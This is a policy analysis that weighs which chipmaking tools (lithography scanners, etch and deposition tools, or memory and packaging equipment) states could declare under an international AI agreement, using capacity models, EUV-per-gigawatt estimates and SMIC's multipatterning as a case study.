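# Which chipmaking tools to declare under an AI agreement: lithography, etch and deposition, or memory and packaging

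## How AI chips are made and what a tool declaration would count

AI chips are integrated circuits specialised for training and running AI models, and large data centres hold thousands of them. Because a developer's supply of chips limits the models it can train and serve, several proposals for international agreements on advanced AI would track every new chip or cap how many the world makes in a year. Signatories could check each other's output by having each state declare its chipmaking tools, since a chip factory, or fab, cannot make more chips than its machines can handle. A tool class is a group of chipmaking machines that do the same job. A modern fab contains dozens of these classes, and three groups are candidates for a declaration: the lithography scanners that print circuit patterns, the etch and deposition tools that carve and coat the silicon, and the tools that stack memory and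 package finished chips.

### From blank wafer to finished package

Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre processor contains all the main parts of a current AI chip. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, it has two compute dies, each about as large as a scanner can print in one go, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A die is a single rectangle of patterned silicon. The compute dies, also called logic dies, do the arithmetic, and the HBM beside them supplies the data. All ten pieces sit on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring that connects them.

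The logic dies begin on a blank silicon wafer, usually 300 mm across, at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates almost all advanced logic. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch lithography company's annual report for 2025, lists the steps that make one layer of a chip. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography scanner projects light through a mask to print a pattern in the resist. After the resist is baked and developed, an etch tool removes the material it leaves bare. An ion implanter may then fire charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties, and the fab strips off the remaining resist. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds polishing tools, which flatten the surface, and inspection tools, which check for defects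 between steps.

Then the wafer goes back to the same machines for its next layer. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) treats a fab as a "re-entrant flow shop" with many loops. These loops matter when estimating a fab's output from its machines, because a wafer that visits a scanner forty times uses forty times as much scanner capacity as one that visits once. The natural unit of work is therefore the exposure, or pass, which is one trip of one wafer through a scanner to print one pattern.

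SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make DRAM, ordinary computer memory, by running their own wafers through the same kind of loop. They then join eight, twelve or more DRAM dies into a stack, with electrical connections running through the silicon. Memory fabs use the same classes of scanners, etchers and deposition tools as logic fabs, and the stacking step adds bonders, which attach one die to another.

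Packaging joins the logic and memory dies. TSMC's process for this is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes its original form, in which the dies sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with no transistors. Making the interposer is much like making a chip. Scanners pattern it, deep-etch tools cut vertical channels, deposition tools line them and plating tools fill them with copper. (Blackwell uses a newer variant that replaces the full slab with a wiring layer and small embedded bridges.) Flip-chip bonders then place the dies on the interposer, an oven melts the solder, and further machines fill the gaps with resin, mould the assembly and grind it thin. Testers check the dies before assembly and the package afterwards, including with a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages.

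The sequence takes months and can cross borders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, models logic fabrication at about 16 weeks before a chip ships and CoWoS packaging at about 8. Tom's Hardware reports that the Blackwell dies TSMC makes in Arizona travel about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging. A declaration covering only tools in the United States would therefore include the scanners used to make those dies but miss the bonders used to package them.

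### The EUV route and the DUV route

A production route is a full way of making an AI chip, from logic wafer and memory to finished package. Two routes are in use, and they differ in how they print the finest layers of the logic die.

On the EUV route, which TSMC follows, scanners using extreme ultraviolet light print those layers. Only ASML makes these scanners. The light's short wavelength usually allows one exposure for a layer that would otherwise take several. Even on this route, older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print most of the layers on a typical chip.

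A fab on the DUV route has no EUV scanners. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is in this position because the Dutch government, at American urging, has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) recounts that SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have turned to immersion DUV scanners, which sharpen the image by holding a film of water between lens and wafer. To reach fine dimensions, SMIC relies on multipatterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser printing, deposition and etch steps. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, a 7-nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps this way, compared with nine using EUV. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, on its 7-nanometre-class line.

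The two routes use most of the same tool classes but in very different proportions, so a given number of immersion scanners or etch tools can correspond to quite different numbers of AI chips, depending on which fab owns them.

### Why count tools at all

AI chips are numerous and easy to lose track of. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, and the large data centres it had individually identified held only 15 percent of the total. There are far fewer EUV scanners. According to an ASML document described in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool* (Hawkins and Leonard, Bloomberg, June 2026), 314 were in operation worldwide and 26 were out of service. That is about 64,000 AI chips for every working scanner.

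The machines are also big and long-lasting. An EUV scanner is the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons. ASML reports that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a register of them would go out of date more slowly than a register of chips, which would need new entries every day.

Work on verification has already proposed checking how many chips a plant can produce, though without much detail. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a plant, or its floor area, to bound the number of chips it could produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes fab inspections to confirm that a plant has the manufacturing capacity its owner claims. Unlike chip counts, tool counts measure what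 a state could make as well as what it has made. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow limits on yearly chip production to stop a build-up of spare capacity that a state could use for a rapid breakout.

### From tools to chips: the capacity model

Turning a number of tools into a number of chips takes a short calculation. For each tool class *i*, the possible yearly output of AI chips is

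$$C_i = \frac{N_i \times P_i \times s_i}{k_i}$$

where *N* is the number of tools, *P* the passes each tool can perform in a year, *s* the share of its time that goes to AI chips, and *k* the passes needed per good chip. For machines other than scanners, a pass is one run of whatever job the machine does. Every chip needs every class on its route, so actual output on that route cannot exceed the smallest of these figures.

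The last term, *k*, depends on yield, the share of dies or packages that work. Suppose a logic wafer needs 24 EUV passes and holds 60 dies, of which 80 percent work. The 48 good dies are enough for 24 chips with two dies each, so each good chip takes one pass. If only 40 percent of the dies work, the same wafer makes 12 chips, and each needs two passes. Yield therefore changes the answer as much as the number of machines does.

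A declaration would supply only *N*. The inspector has to estimate the other three terms, and even *P*, the most mechanical of them, is hard to estimate. ASML rates its current mainstream EUV scanner at 220 wafers an hour, which would come to about 1.9 million passes a year if the machine never stopped. Kandek (2026), summarising an interview with the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, reports that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 2 million EUV passes and roughly 3.5 scanners, which implies only about 570,000 passes per scanner per year. An inspector who relied on the rated speed would overstate the scanners' capacity more than threefold.

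Several things probably contribute to the gap. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has complained that ASML consistently overstates throughput by misrepresenting the dose, which is roughly how long the machine must expose each wafer. Older scanners are slower, and all scanners need maintenance. Fabs also leave some capacity idle on purpose. According to FabTime's newsletter on fab management, planners usually schedule tools to be busy no more than 85 percent of the time, because queues grow long when machines run close to full. *P* can also rise without a change in *N*, as it did when ASML completed upgrades in 2025 that brought scanners already in customers' fabs up to the 220-wafer specification.

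### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for an imaginary country with one production route and three tool classes. For the bonders, a pass means placing one die or memory stack, and each chip needs ten placements, as a Blackwell does.

| Tool class | Tools | Passes per tool per year | Share of time on AI chips | Passes per good chip | Possible AI chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
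| Scanners | 10 | 100,000 | 10% | 1 | 100,000 |
| Etch tools | 60 | 50,000 | 20% | 10 | 60,000 |
| Bonders | 20 | 25,000 | 80% | 10 | 40,000 |

The country can make at most 40,000 AI chips a year. Bonders are its limiting tool class, meaning the class whose capacity runs out first, so adding ten scanners or any other tools would not raise output. Twenty more bonders would raise bonding capacity to 80,000 chips, but output would rise only to 60,000, because etch tools would then be the limiting class. Factory engineers use "bottleneck" in much the same way. INFICON, which supplies the chip industry, defines it as the machine group with the highest loading "for a given product mix". The product mix matters because a chip design with more memory stacks or fewer layers would change the last two columns of the table and could make another class the limiting one, even if no one bought a machine.

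Suppose the country makes as many chips as it can, 40,000, and an inspector sees only one line of the table. The ceiling is the largest chip output that the declared number of tools could support, and slack is the gap between that ceiling and actual output. From the scanners, the inspector would infer a ceiling of 100,000, with slack of 60,000. From the etch tools, the ceiling would be 60,000 and the slack 20,000. From the bonders, the ceiling would be 40,000, with no slack. All three ceilings are valid upper limits on output.

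This still assumes that the inspector knows how each fab divides its time between AI chips and everything else. A cautious inspector who doesn't know this has to assume that every tool could be used for AI chips all year. The ceilings then become 1,000,000 chips for scanners, 300,000 for etch tools and 50,000 for bonders. The scanner figure is now 25 times actual output, mainly because the scanners are used for phones and other products nine-tenths of the time. Some of that gap is real potential, since a government could order its fabs to switch to AI chips. But the country could not reach a million chips without also buying many more etch tools and bonders, which a scanner count alone would not show.

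### The scarcest tool and the best tool to declare

Listing whichever class of tool limits production would work in the example for that year, but it may not work over the life of an agreement. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory later in 2025. Negotiators who chose a class by scarcity alone would have wanted a different one within a year. Scarcity also attracts investment. If bonders are easy to buy, a state can double its stock, which would soon make an earlier declaration useless. A class with spare capacity today may be the better one to declare if nobody can quietly add to it.

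Five tests bear on the choice of which tools to declare. The most obvious is whether the declared tools set a tight ceiling on chip output. An inspector should be able to work out this tight ceiling from obtainable information, without the fab's private data on yield and scheduling.

The class should also be necessary on every production route. Otherwise the inferred ceiling can be false, which is worse than its being loose. SMIC has no EUV scanners but still makes AI chips, so a count of EUV scanners would wrongly imply that it can make none. Where two routes exist, an inspector needs to add the ceilings for both.

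The next requirement is that few companies make the tool, because inspectors can check a buyer's declaration against the sellers' records. With a single supplier, they can compare one sales ledger with the declared total. The comparison becomes laborious and easier to cheat when there are many suppliers, some of them inside the declaring state.

A declared tool should be hard to hide or replace. EUV scanners are hard to hide because, according to ASML's document, they report continuously to the company and customers cannot relocate them without its help. Yet in the spring of 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one had reached China, leaving ASML to try to prove that none had. Replacement is a slower risk. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) reports that SMIC is testing an immersion scanner from the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng,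 but that lithography tools take years to become commercially viable. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* finds that China has already matched foreign capabilities in simpler areas such as packaging and testing chips.

Finally, the tool should have little use outside AI, which means a share *s* close to one in the model. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, but took 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS packaging supply, even after TSMC expanded it. Packaging tools therefore look strong on this test, and EUV scanners look weak because they also print phone and PC processors. The order is roughly reversed on makers and replacement.

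## The case for declaring only lithography scanners

The case for declaring only lithography scanners starts with EUV machines, which do best on the tests of supply and replacement. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the March 2026 interview that Kandek summarised, Patel puts their price at $300 million to $400 million each. ASML is the only maker, and Patel sees no competitor close to it, though China may have some EUV machines of its own by the end of the decade.

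Making and delivering an EUV scanner also leaves many records. The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that carries the mask comes from Connecticut, and the most important optics come from Carl Zeiss in Germany. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it to the customer on many planes and rebuilds it in the fab, which takes months. An inspector who distrusted ASML's sales ledger could check it against customs records or Zeiss's output. Patel thinks each scanner needs 18 mirrors, so 65 scanners would need nearly 1,200.

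ASML can make about 65 standard ("low-NA") scanners in 2026. In its second-quarter results in July, ASML (2026) planned to increase this by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, to about 110. These figures exclude its newer "high-NA" scanners, which print finer detail. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), by October chief executive Christophe Fouquet expected to fall short of demand in both years and was considering a larger increase for 2028. The July plan alone would bring output by 2028 to roughly the level that Patel, in March, had expected only by 2030.

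Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, estimates that TSMC could get 38 of the 88 EUV scanners ASML makes in 2027, though it wants about 45, as Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. With supply this short, most new scanners probably have a customer waiting who would notice if one went elsewhere.

EUV scanners print the finest layers of both advanced logic and much advanced DRAM. Patel estimates that EUV accounts for about 28 percent of the cost of a finished 3-nanometre logic wafer and a percentage in the teens for DRAM. The DRAM share is rising, and the newest DRAM generations use more EUV and immersion layers, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with investors. A single register of EUV scanners would therefore cover machines that make the processor and machines that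 make the HBM beside it.

Wasil and colleagues propose counting scanners as part of a broader plan for inspecting chip plants, modeled on chemical weapons inspections, in which inspectors tour a site and check its records. Inspectors could use the number of scanners to bound a plant's output, and if they found an EUV scanner, they could work out fairly easily what kind of chips the plant could produce. The plan depends on the state letting inspectors in, and its obvious weakness is that the state could have a second, undeclared plant. Wasil and colleagues also don't give a figure for how many chips a scanner represents.

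### Khan's three options

The most detailed argument for singling out lithography comes from work on export controls. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares three packages of controls with which the United States and its allies could slow China's construction of advanced fabs by refusing to sell it equipment.

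Option 1A covers only lithography. The Netherlands would keep refusing to export EUV scanners, and both it and Japan would refuse to export immersion scanners. Supporting controls would cover parts for EUV scanners and the Japanese machines that process the resist. They would also cover slower printing methods, such as electron beams, which a state could use to make small batches of military chips.

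Khan considers this option simple and precise. Each lithography tool is made for a particular range of nodes (chip generations, named in nanometres), so a government can choose which generations to block. A fab that cannot get scanners for a node also has no reason to buy the etchers, deposition tools and implanters that would work alongside them, so governments could leave those machines uncontrolled and avoid much licensing work. The United States would need only two partners for the main controls, though one, the Netherlands, might not agree to strict ones.

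Option 1B is the fallback if the Dutch stay out. It controls non-lithography tools that China would struggle to replace, such as atomic layer etchers, advanced ion implanters, and the machines that measure and inspect wafers. The United States and Japan could impose many of these controls together. But some of these tools work across several nodes, so exporting governments would have to license them by destination, approving a machine for an older fab but refusing it to a newer one. Khan also expected this option to lose its effect sooner, because China's toolmakers had better prospects outside lithography.

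Option 1C combines the two and is the most complicated. Khan argues for it partly on diplomatic grounds, saying the Dutch and Japanese would be more willing to restrict their own companies if Washington restricted American ones. It would also be much harder for China to get around, because China would have to replace every class of tool at once. If governments blocked only lithography, China could put billions of dollars a year into building scanners and, if that worked, import everything else.

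One of Khan's own tables complicates the claim that lithography is specific to a chip generation. Immersion scanners become necessary at 28 nanometres and EUV scanners at 5. There is another threshold at 16 nanometres, where fabs need equipment for building a new shape of transistor but no new kind of scanner. An inspector therefore could not tell from the number of immersion scanners whether a fab was making 28-nanometre chips for cars or 7-nanometre chips for AI.

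### SMIC reaches 7 nanometres

When Khan wrote, China could make a small volume of 14-nanometre chips. Khan judged that the Dutch refusal to license EUV exports would limit Chinese fabs to the 7-nanometre node. SMIC has since reached 7 nanometres without EUV. According to Patel, all of China's 7- and 14-nanometre capacity uses DUV scanners from ASML.

The forecast was reasonable, but 7 nanometres is good enough for AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Khan's brief already described a control starting at 5 nanometres, where EUV becomes essential, as a fallback with a muted effect, because chips made just outside it would cost less than twice as much as the best available. Option 1A therefore includes immersion scanners.

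Governments have not fully adopted that part. In October 2025 ASML could still sell China one of its immersion models, the NXT:1980Di, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Tom's Hardware reports that China bought 41 percent of the lithography systems ASML sold in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. ASML sold 300 new systems of all types in 2025, so Chinese buyers got about 100 machines that year, even though they could not buy EUV scanners.

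Khan's point about complementary tools holds only where a fab has no other way to print a given node. At 7 nanometres, a fab without EUV can use multiple patterning, which requires more etching and deposition, so it still has good reason to buy tools for those steps.

China has been slower to produce its own scanners than its own chips. Khan reported that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) planned to introduce an immersion scanner soon, with less than a third of the leading machines' throughput. Almost two years later, Patel and Ahmad (2022) wrote in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* that SMEE's immersion tools still did not work. Patel is now sure that China will be making DUV scanners without foreign parts by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number a shot in the dark. He also expects China to have working EUV scanners by then, but not many. If he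 is right, ASML's sales records will remain a good check on EUV declarations for longer than on immersion declarations.

### From refusing tools to counting them

Only some of Khan's reasoning applies to a declaration. An export ban works if the fab lacks one essential machine, regardless of how many chips that machine could have printed. An inspector who wants to infer output needs to know how many chips the declared machines can print. A fab with no EUV scanners cannot mass-produce 3-nanometre chips, but a fab with ten might be making many AI chips or none.

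The argument about complementary tools also changes for declarations. Khan argued for ignoring etchers and deposition tools because a fab without scanners would not buy them. But a fab making a declaration already has scanners, and an inspector can't determine from the scanner count whether it has enough other equipment to keep them in use.

The physical arguments transfer better to a register. Khan knew of no case in which anyone in China had diverted chipmaking equipment from one fab to another, and thought the risk was low because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the supplier's help to install. A register would also have to rule out Lutnick's concern in 2026, about an EUV scanner crossing a border without permission.

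Declaring scanners has two advantages over refusing to sell them. The main political obstacle to option 1A was that the Netherlands might not want to turn away a large customer, whereas a declaration would require ASML to disclose its records but let it keep selling. A declaration would also include machines that fabs already own. Khan expected a ban starting at 45 nanometres to have limited effect on China's supply of such chips because SMIC already had so much capacity, and a declaration would count that capacity.

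### EUV scanners per gigawatt

Patel's interview supplies the conversion that Wasil and colleagues left out. It starts from a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, meaning enough of them to fill a data centre of that capacity. Patel says this takes about 55,000 logic wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 DRAM wafers. A 3-nanometre wafer has around 70 lithography layers, of which 20 use EUV. At one pass per layer, the 3-nanometre wafers need

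$$55{,}000 \times 20 = 1.1 \text{ million EUV passes}$$

Patel estimates a total of about 2 million passes once the other wafers are added, but doesn't break down the remaining 900,000. Even at 20 passes each, the 5-nanometre wafers would need only 120,000 of these. That leaves between 780,000 and 900,000 for the DRAM, or about five per wafer.

On the supply side, Patel assumes that a scanner handles about 75 wafers an hour and is running 90 percent of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that gives

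$$75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760 \approx 591{,}000 \text{ passes per scanner}$$

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 scanners, which Patel rounds to 3.5. At 3.5 scanners, each would make 65 passes for every hour of the year, or about 72 for every hour it runs, so the figures agree apart from a little rounding. The scanners would cost about $1.2 billion, against roughly $50 billion for the data centre, and would go on producing chips for years. A government determined to build a secret stock of AI chips would hardly be put off by that price, but it would find the scanners hard to obtain.

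The result depends heavily on a few inputs. Each row below changes one of Patel's assumptions and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | EUV passes per gigawatt | Passes per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 2.0 million | 591,000 | 3.4 |
| 15 EUV layers on 3-nanometre wafers | 1.7 million | 591,000 | 2.9 |
| 25 EUV layers on 3-nanometre wafers | 2.3 million | 591,000 | 3.8 |
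| Two more EUV layers on DRAM wafers | 2.3 million | 591,000 | 4.0 |
| DRAM made without EUV | 1.1–1.2 million | 591,000 | about 2 |
| Scanners running 70 percent of the time | 2.0 million | 460,000 | 4.3 |
| ASML's rated speed of 220 wafers an hour | 2.0 million | 1,730,000 | 1.2 |

A gigawatt takes three times as many DRAM wafers as 3-nanometre wafers, so one extra EUV layer on the DRAM adds three times as many passes as one extra layer on the logic. An inspector would need to know which generation of DRAM goes into the HBM, because newer generations need more scanners.

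The largest uncertainty is how fast the scanners run. A hundred EUV scanners could supply about 30 gigawatts of chips a year at Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour, or nearly 90 at ASML's rated speed. To be safe, an inspector setting a ceiling would have to lean towards the faster figure. Upgrades to installed scanners are another source of error, though Nordqvist points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) that they raise output only if the rest of the factory keeps pace.

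The ratio also counts scanners in two kinds of fab. Of the 3.4 scanners, about two print logic wafers and the rest print DRAM. Suppose a country has 35 EUV scanners, all in logic fabs, and imports its HBM. Dividing by 3.5 gives a ceiling of 10 gigawatts a year. But its fabs only have to print the logic, which takes about two scanners per gigawatt, so they could support around 17. The declaration would therefore have to list logic and memory scanners separately. Patel says companies cannot quickly convert a DRAM fab to logic, or the reverse, so the two lists should be fairly stable.

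Patel applies the ratio to the whole world. He believes 250 to 300 EUV scanners are already installed, and planned production would bring the total to about 700 by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. (ASML's own document puts the number in operation at 314, which suggests his starting figure is slightly low.) Patel expects EUV to be what limits AI chip output by then. He adds that phones and PCs will take some of this capacity, so the 200 gigawatts is a ceiling, not his forecast of production.

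### Adding immersion scanners

This arithmetic doesn't cover advanced chips made with DUV scanners, and a count of EUV scanners alone would put SMIC's maximum output of such chips at zero. If the agreement included China, the declaration would have to extend to immersion scanners, and the case for declaring only lithography is much weaker there.

There are more immersion scanners than EUV scanners. ASML can make about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, twice its EUV capacity, and plans to expand both at the same rate. Japan's Nikon also makes them, although Patel and Ahmad assumed in 2022 that ASML had most of the market. Inspectors would have to reconcile sales records from at least two companies, and from more once Chinese scanners entered production.

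The bigger difficulty is that immersion scanners also make many ordinary chips. Khan notes that fabs mostly use them for chips at 45 nanometres and below, and that SMIC uses them at 40. The brief's list of fabs in this range includes Renesas in Japan, which makes chips for cars, and GlobalFoundries in Germany. Even when a fab uses EUV, DUV scanners print 50 of the 70 layers on a 3-nanometre wafer, so the 3-nanometre wafers for one gigawatt of Rubin chips take about 2.75 million DUV passes. That is more than all the EUV passes for the same gigawatt, although simpler DUV machines will handle some of the DUV passes.

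If AI chips took up only 5 percent of a country's immersion scanner time, a ceiling that assumed they took up all of it would be twenty times actual output. States might reduce this gap by registering every immersion scanner but counting towards the ceiling only those in fabs able to make chips at 16 nanometres or below. This would resemble the licensing by destination in Khan's option 1B and raise the same worry about machines moving from an older fab to a newer one. Khan suggested two safeguards: inspections, or refusing licences to any company that also owned an advanced fab. The second would not work for a declaration that had to include SMIC, which makes both 40-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. Inspectors would have to go into its fabs and establish which scanners do which work. The same model of scanner could be in either kind of fab, so they would have to look at the etch and deposition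 tools around it.

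## The case for adding etch and deposition tools where chips are made without EUV

The main reason to declare etch and deposition tools where fabs make AI chips without EUV is that multipatterning requires extra etching and deposition. How much extra depends on whether the fab multiplies its lines by printing them again or by depositing them.

### Printing one layer several times

The pitch of a pattern is the distance from one line to the next. The finest pitch a scanner can print in a single exposure is

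$$p = \frac{2c\lambda}{A}$$

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *A* is the numerical aperture (how widely the lens gathers light) and *c* is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25. An immersion scanner has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a theoretical limit of about 71 nanometres. Raley, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes*, put the practical limit at 80.

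SMIC has to go well below that. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, the newest version of SMIC's 7-nanometre process, and found that its finest wiring had a pitch of 32.5 nanometres (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

The most direct way to get a finer pitch is to print the layer in several rounds. The fab prints a set of widely spaced lines and etches them into a hard mask, a tough film that holds the pattern. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints a second set of lines in the gaps and etches those too. Two rounds halve the pitch, and three reduce it to a third. Triple patterning takes three exposures and three etches, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*. Each round also needs its own films, cleaning and measurement, and a full cycle can take dozens of steps, according to SemiAnalysis.

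The difficulty is aligning each new set of lines exactly between the old ones. Dolejsi writes in *How To Write Small and Do Other Things Small Part 2* that modern immersion scanners have a placement error of under 1.5 nanometres, but that four rounds are still hard once variations in the lines' width are added.

### Depositing the extra lines

Self-aligned patterning avoids most of these repeat exposures. The fab prints one set of lines and uses them as temporary supports, called mandrels, for a deposited film. The film left on the sides of each mandrel forms two new lines, called spacers. Doing this once is self-aligned double patterning, and doing it twice is self-aligned quadruple patterning. Raley and colleagues' quadruple process starts from a pitch of 120 nanometres:

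1. An immersion scanner prints the first lines in resist.
2. A deposition tool coats them with an even film.
3. An etch tool cuts straight down through the film, leaving it only on the sides of the lines, and removes the lines themselves. The pitch is now 60 nanometres.
4. An etch tool transfers the spacers into the layer below, which makes a new set of mandrels.
5. A deposition tool coats these with a second film.
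6. An etch tool again leaves only the sides and removes the mandrels. The pitch is now 30 nanometres.
7. An etch tool transfers the finished pattern into a hard mask.

The fab uses the scanner only in the first step. The thickness of the film determines where the new lines go, so the fab doesn't have to align a second printed set with the first. But if the film is slightly too thick or thin, some gaps widen and others shrink, a fault known as pitch walking. The accuracy of the spacing therefore depends on the deposition and etch tools instead of the scanner's alignment.

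Spacers also form closed loops around the mandrels, but a circuit needs separate pieces of wire. The fab has to remove the unwanted parts with further exposures, known as cuts or blocks, which use up much of the scanner time that the method saves. Raley and colleagues assume two cuts for a fine metal layer. In 2017, the Belgian research institute imec assumed three for a 32-nanometre layer made using only immersion scanners. Dolejsi recalls Brian Krzanich, then head of Intel, saying that Intel's quadruple patterning needed five or six exposures. SemiWiki reports that Chinese groups presenting at a 2023 conference considered six masks for one layer.

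### How the work moves between tools

The table below counts the steps for one fine layer. It assumes one etch per cut and leaves out the films under the resist, which every exposure needs in some form. The counts for quadruple patterning are ranges because Raley and colleagues list four etch steps, while Semiconductor Digest describes a similar Tokyo Electron process with four plasma etches and two wet ones.

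| Method | Exposures | Spacer depositions | Etches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single EUV exposure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Triple print-and-etch | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-aligned double, one cut | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Self-aligned quadruple, lines only | 1 | 2 | 4–6 |
| Self-aligned quadruple, two cuts | 3 | 2 | 6–8 |
| Self-aligned quadruple, three cuts | 4 | 2 | 7–9 |

Quadruple patterning with two cuts takes as many exposures as triple print-and-etch, but it takes at least twice as many etches and adds two depositions that the other method doesn't need. It produces lines four times as dense as the fab could print directly, while triple print-and-etch produces lines three times as dense.

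The choice of method can therefore change which class of tool limits output. Suppose a fab can perform 300,000 exposures and 500,000 etches a month on its fine layers. With triple print-and-etch, the scanners can handle 100,000 layers and the etch tools about 167,000, so scanners are the limiting class. If the fab switches to quadruple patterning with two cuts and eight etches, the scanners can still handle 100,000 layers but the etch tools only 62,500, so etch becomes the limiting class even though the fab has not bought or sold a machine. The fab could then raise output by 60 percent by buying only etch tools, and an inspector who counted only scanners would miss the increase.

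SMIC appears to use both self-aligned methods in N+3. Ahmad and Wagner infer quadruple patterning for the transistor fins and the lowest metal layer, and double patterning for the next two metal layers. Those four layers would take 4 exposures, 6 spacer depositions and 14 etches by Raley and colleagues' step counts, not counting cuts. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible successor, N+4, in which both double-patterned layers would probably move to quadruple patterning. That would raise the totals to 8 depositions and 16 etches but leave the exposures for the lines at 4. SMIC could then need a third more spacer deposition per wafer without more scanner time, unless the finer layers also needed extra cuts.

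EUV removes much of the etch and deposition work that multipatterning requires. imec estimated that a single EUV exposure needs roughly 80 percent fewer process steps than an all-immersion approach. Fabs with EUV still do some multipatterning. SemiAnalysis describes an Intel metal layer that took three EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps. Both kinds of fab use etch and deposition tools heavily, but a fab without EUV has no simpler way to make its finest layers.

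### What a second count would add

Counting immersion scanners alone can give a very loose upper limit on chip output. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in early 2023, estimated that SMIC already had more than a hundred DUV scanners and could rearrange them to make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. Adding other Chinese chipmakers' scanners would have taken the total far past TSMC's 7-nanometre capacity.

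The estimate covers only scanners. To switch, those fabs would also need enough etch and deposition tools to turn each fine exposure into several lines, and many of them were equipped for chips that don't need this. DUV scanners usually print mature chips in single exposures, as Tom's Hardware notes. Counting the etch and deposition tools might therefore give a much lower ceiling. It could also give some warning of a switch, because a fab would have to buy the tools it lacked first.

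Self-aligned patterning also lets a fab use older scanners. SemiAnalysis calculated that a "dry" DUV scanner, without the film of water, could reach a pitch of 40 nanometres, the finest in TSMC's 7-nanometre process, through quadruple patterning. The scanner would have to print lines at a pitch of 160 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.93, this corresponds to a *c* of 0.385, well above the physical limit. Still older scanners, with a wavelength of 248 nanometres, could do the same for 16-nanometre chips. SemiAnalysis expected both approaches to be uneconomic compared with immersion but affordable for a state. A declaration limited to EUV and immersion scanners would miss a fab that did this, but adding etch and deposition tools would cover the machines that carried out most of the patterning steps.

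If a fab's operator says it makes only 40-nanometre chips, but it has far more spacer deposition and plasma etch capacity per scanner than those chips require, inspectors would have a reason to look inside.

They would have to work out the ratio for a whole site, though. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers. The United States restricts one as an advanced fab, while SMIC says the other runs only older processes and can import tools for it more freely. If each building declared its own machines, the scanners might be on one list and the etch tools that process the same wafers on the other.

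### Counting thousands of chambers

There are many more etch tools than scanners. Chipmakers spent about $18.5 billion on dry etch tools in 2024, according to CSET's analysis of sales data from the research firm TechInsights. IAPS puts the cheaper machines in a fab at $5 million to $10 million each. At those prices, that spending would buy between 1,850 and 3,700 etch tools. By comparison, ASML sold 131 immersion scanners in 2025.

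Counting machines is also a poor way to measure etch and deposition capacity. A tool usually has several chambers around a shared robot, each processing its own wafer, and two machines of the same model can have different numbers of chambers. AMEC, one of China's largest etch-tool makers, reports its installed base in chambers. It had more than 8,800 on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). That averages about 40 per line, even though AMEC had only about 5 percent of the dry etch market in 2024. A useful declaration would have to list chambers, and inspectors would need to check whether a fab had added any to a machine it had already declared.

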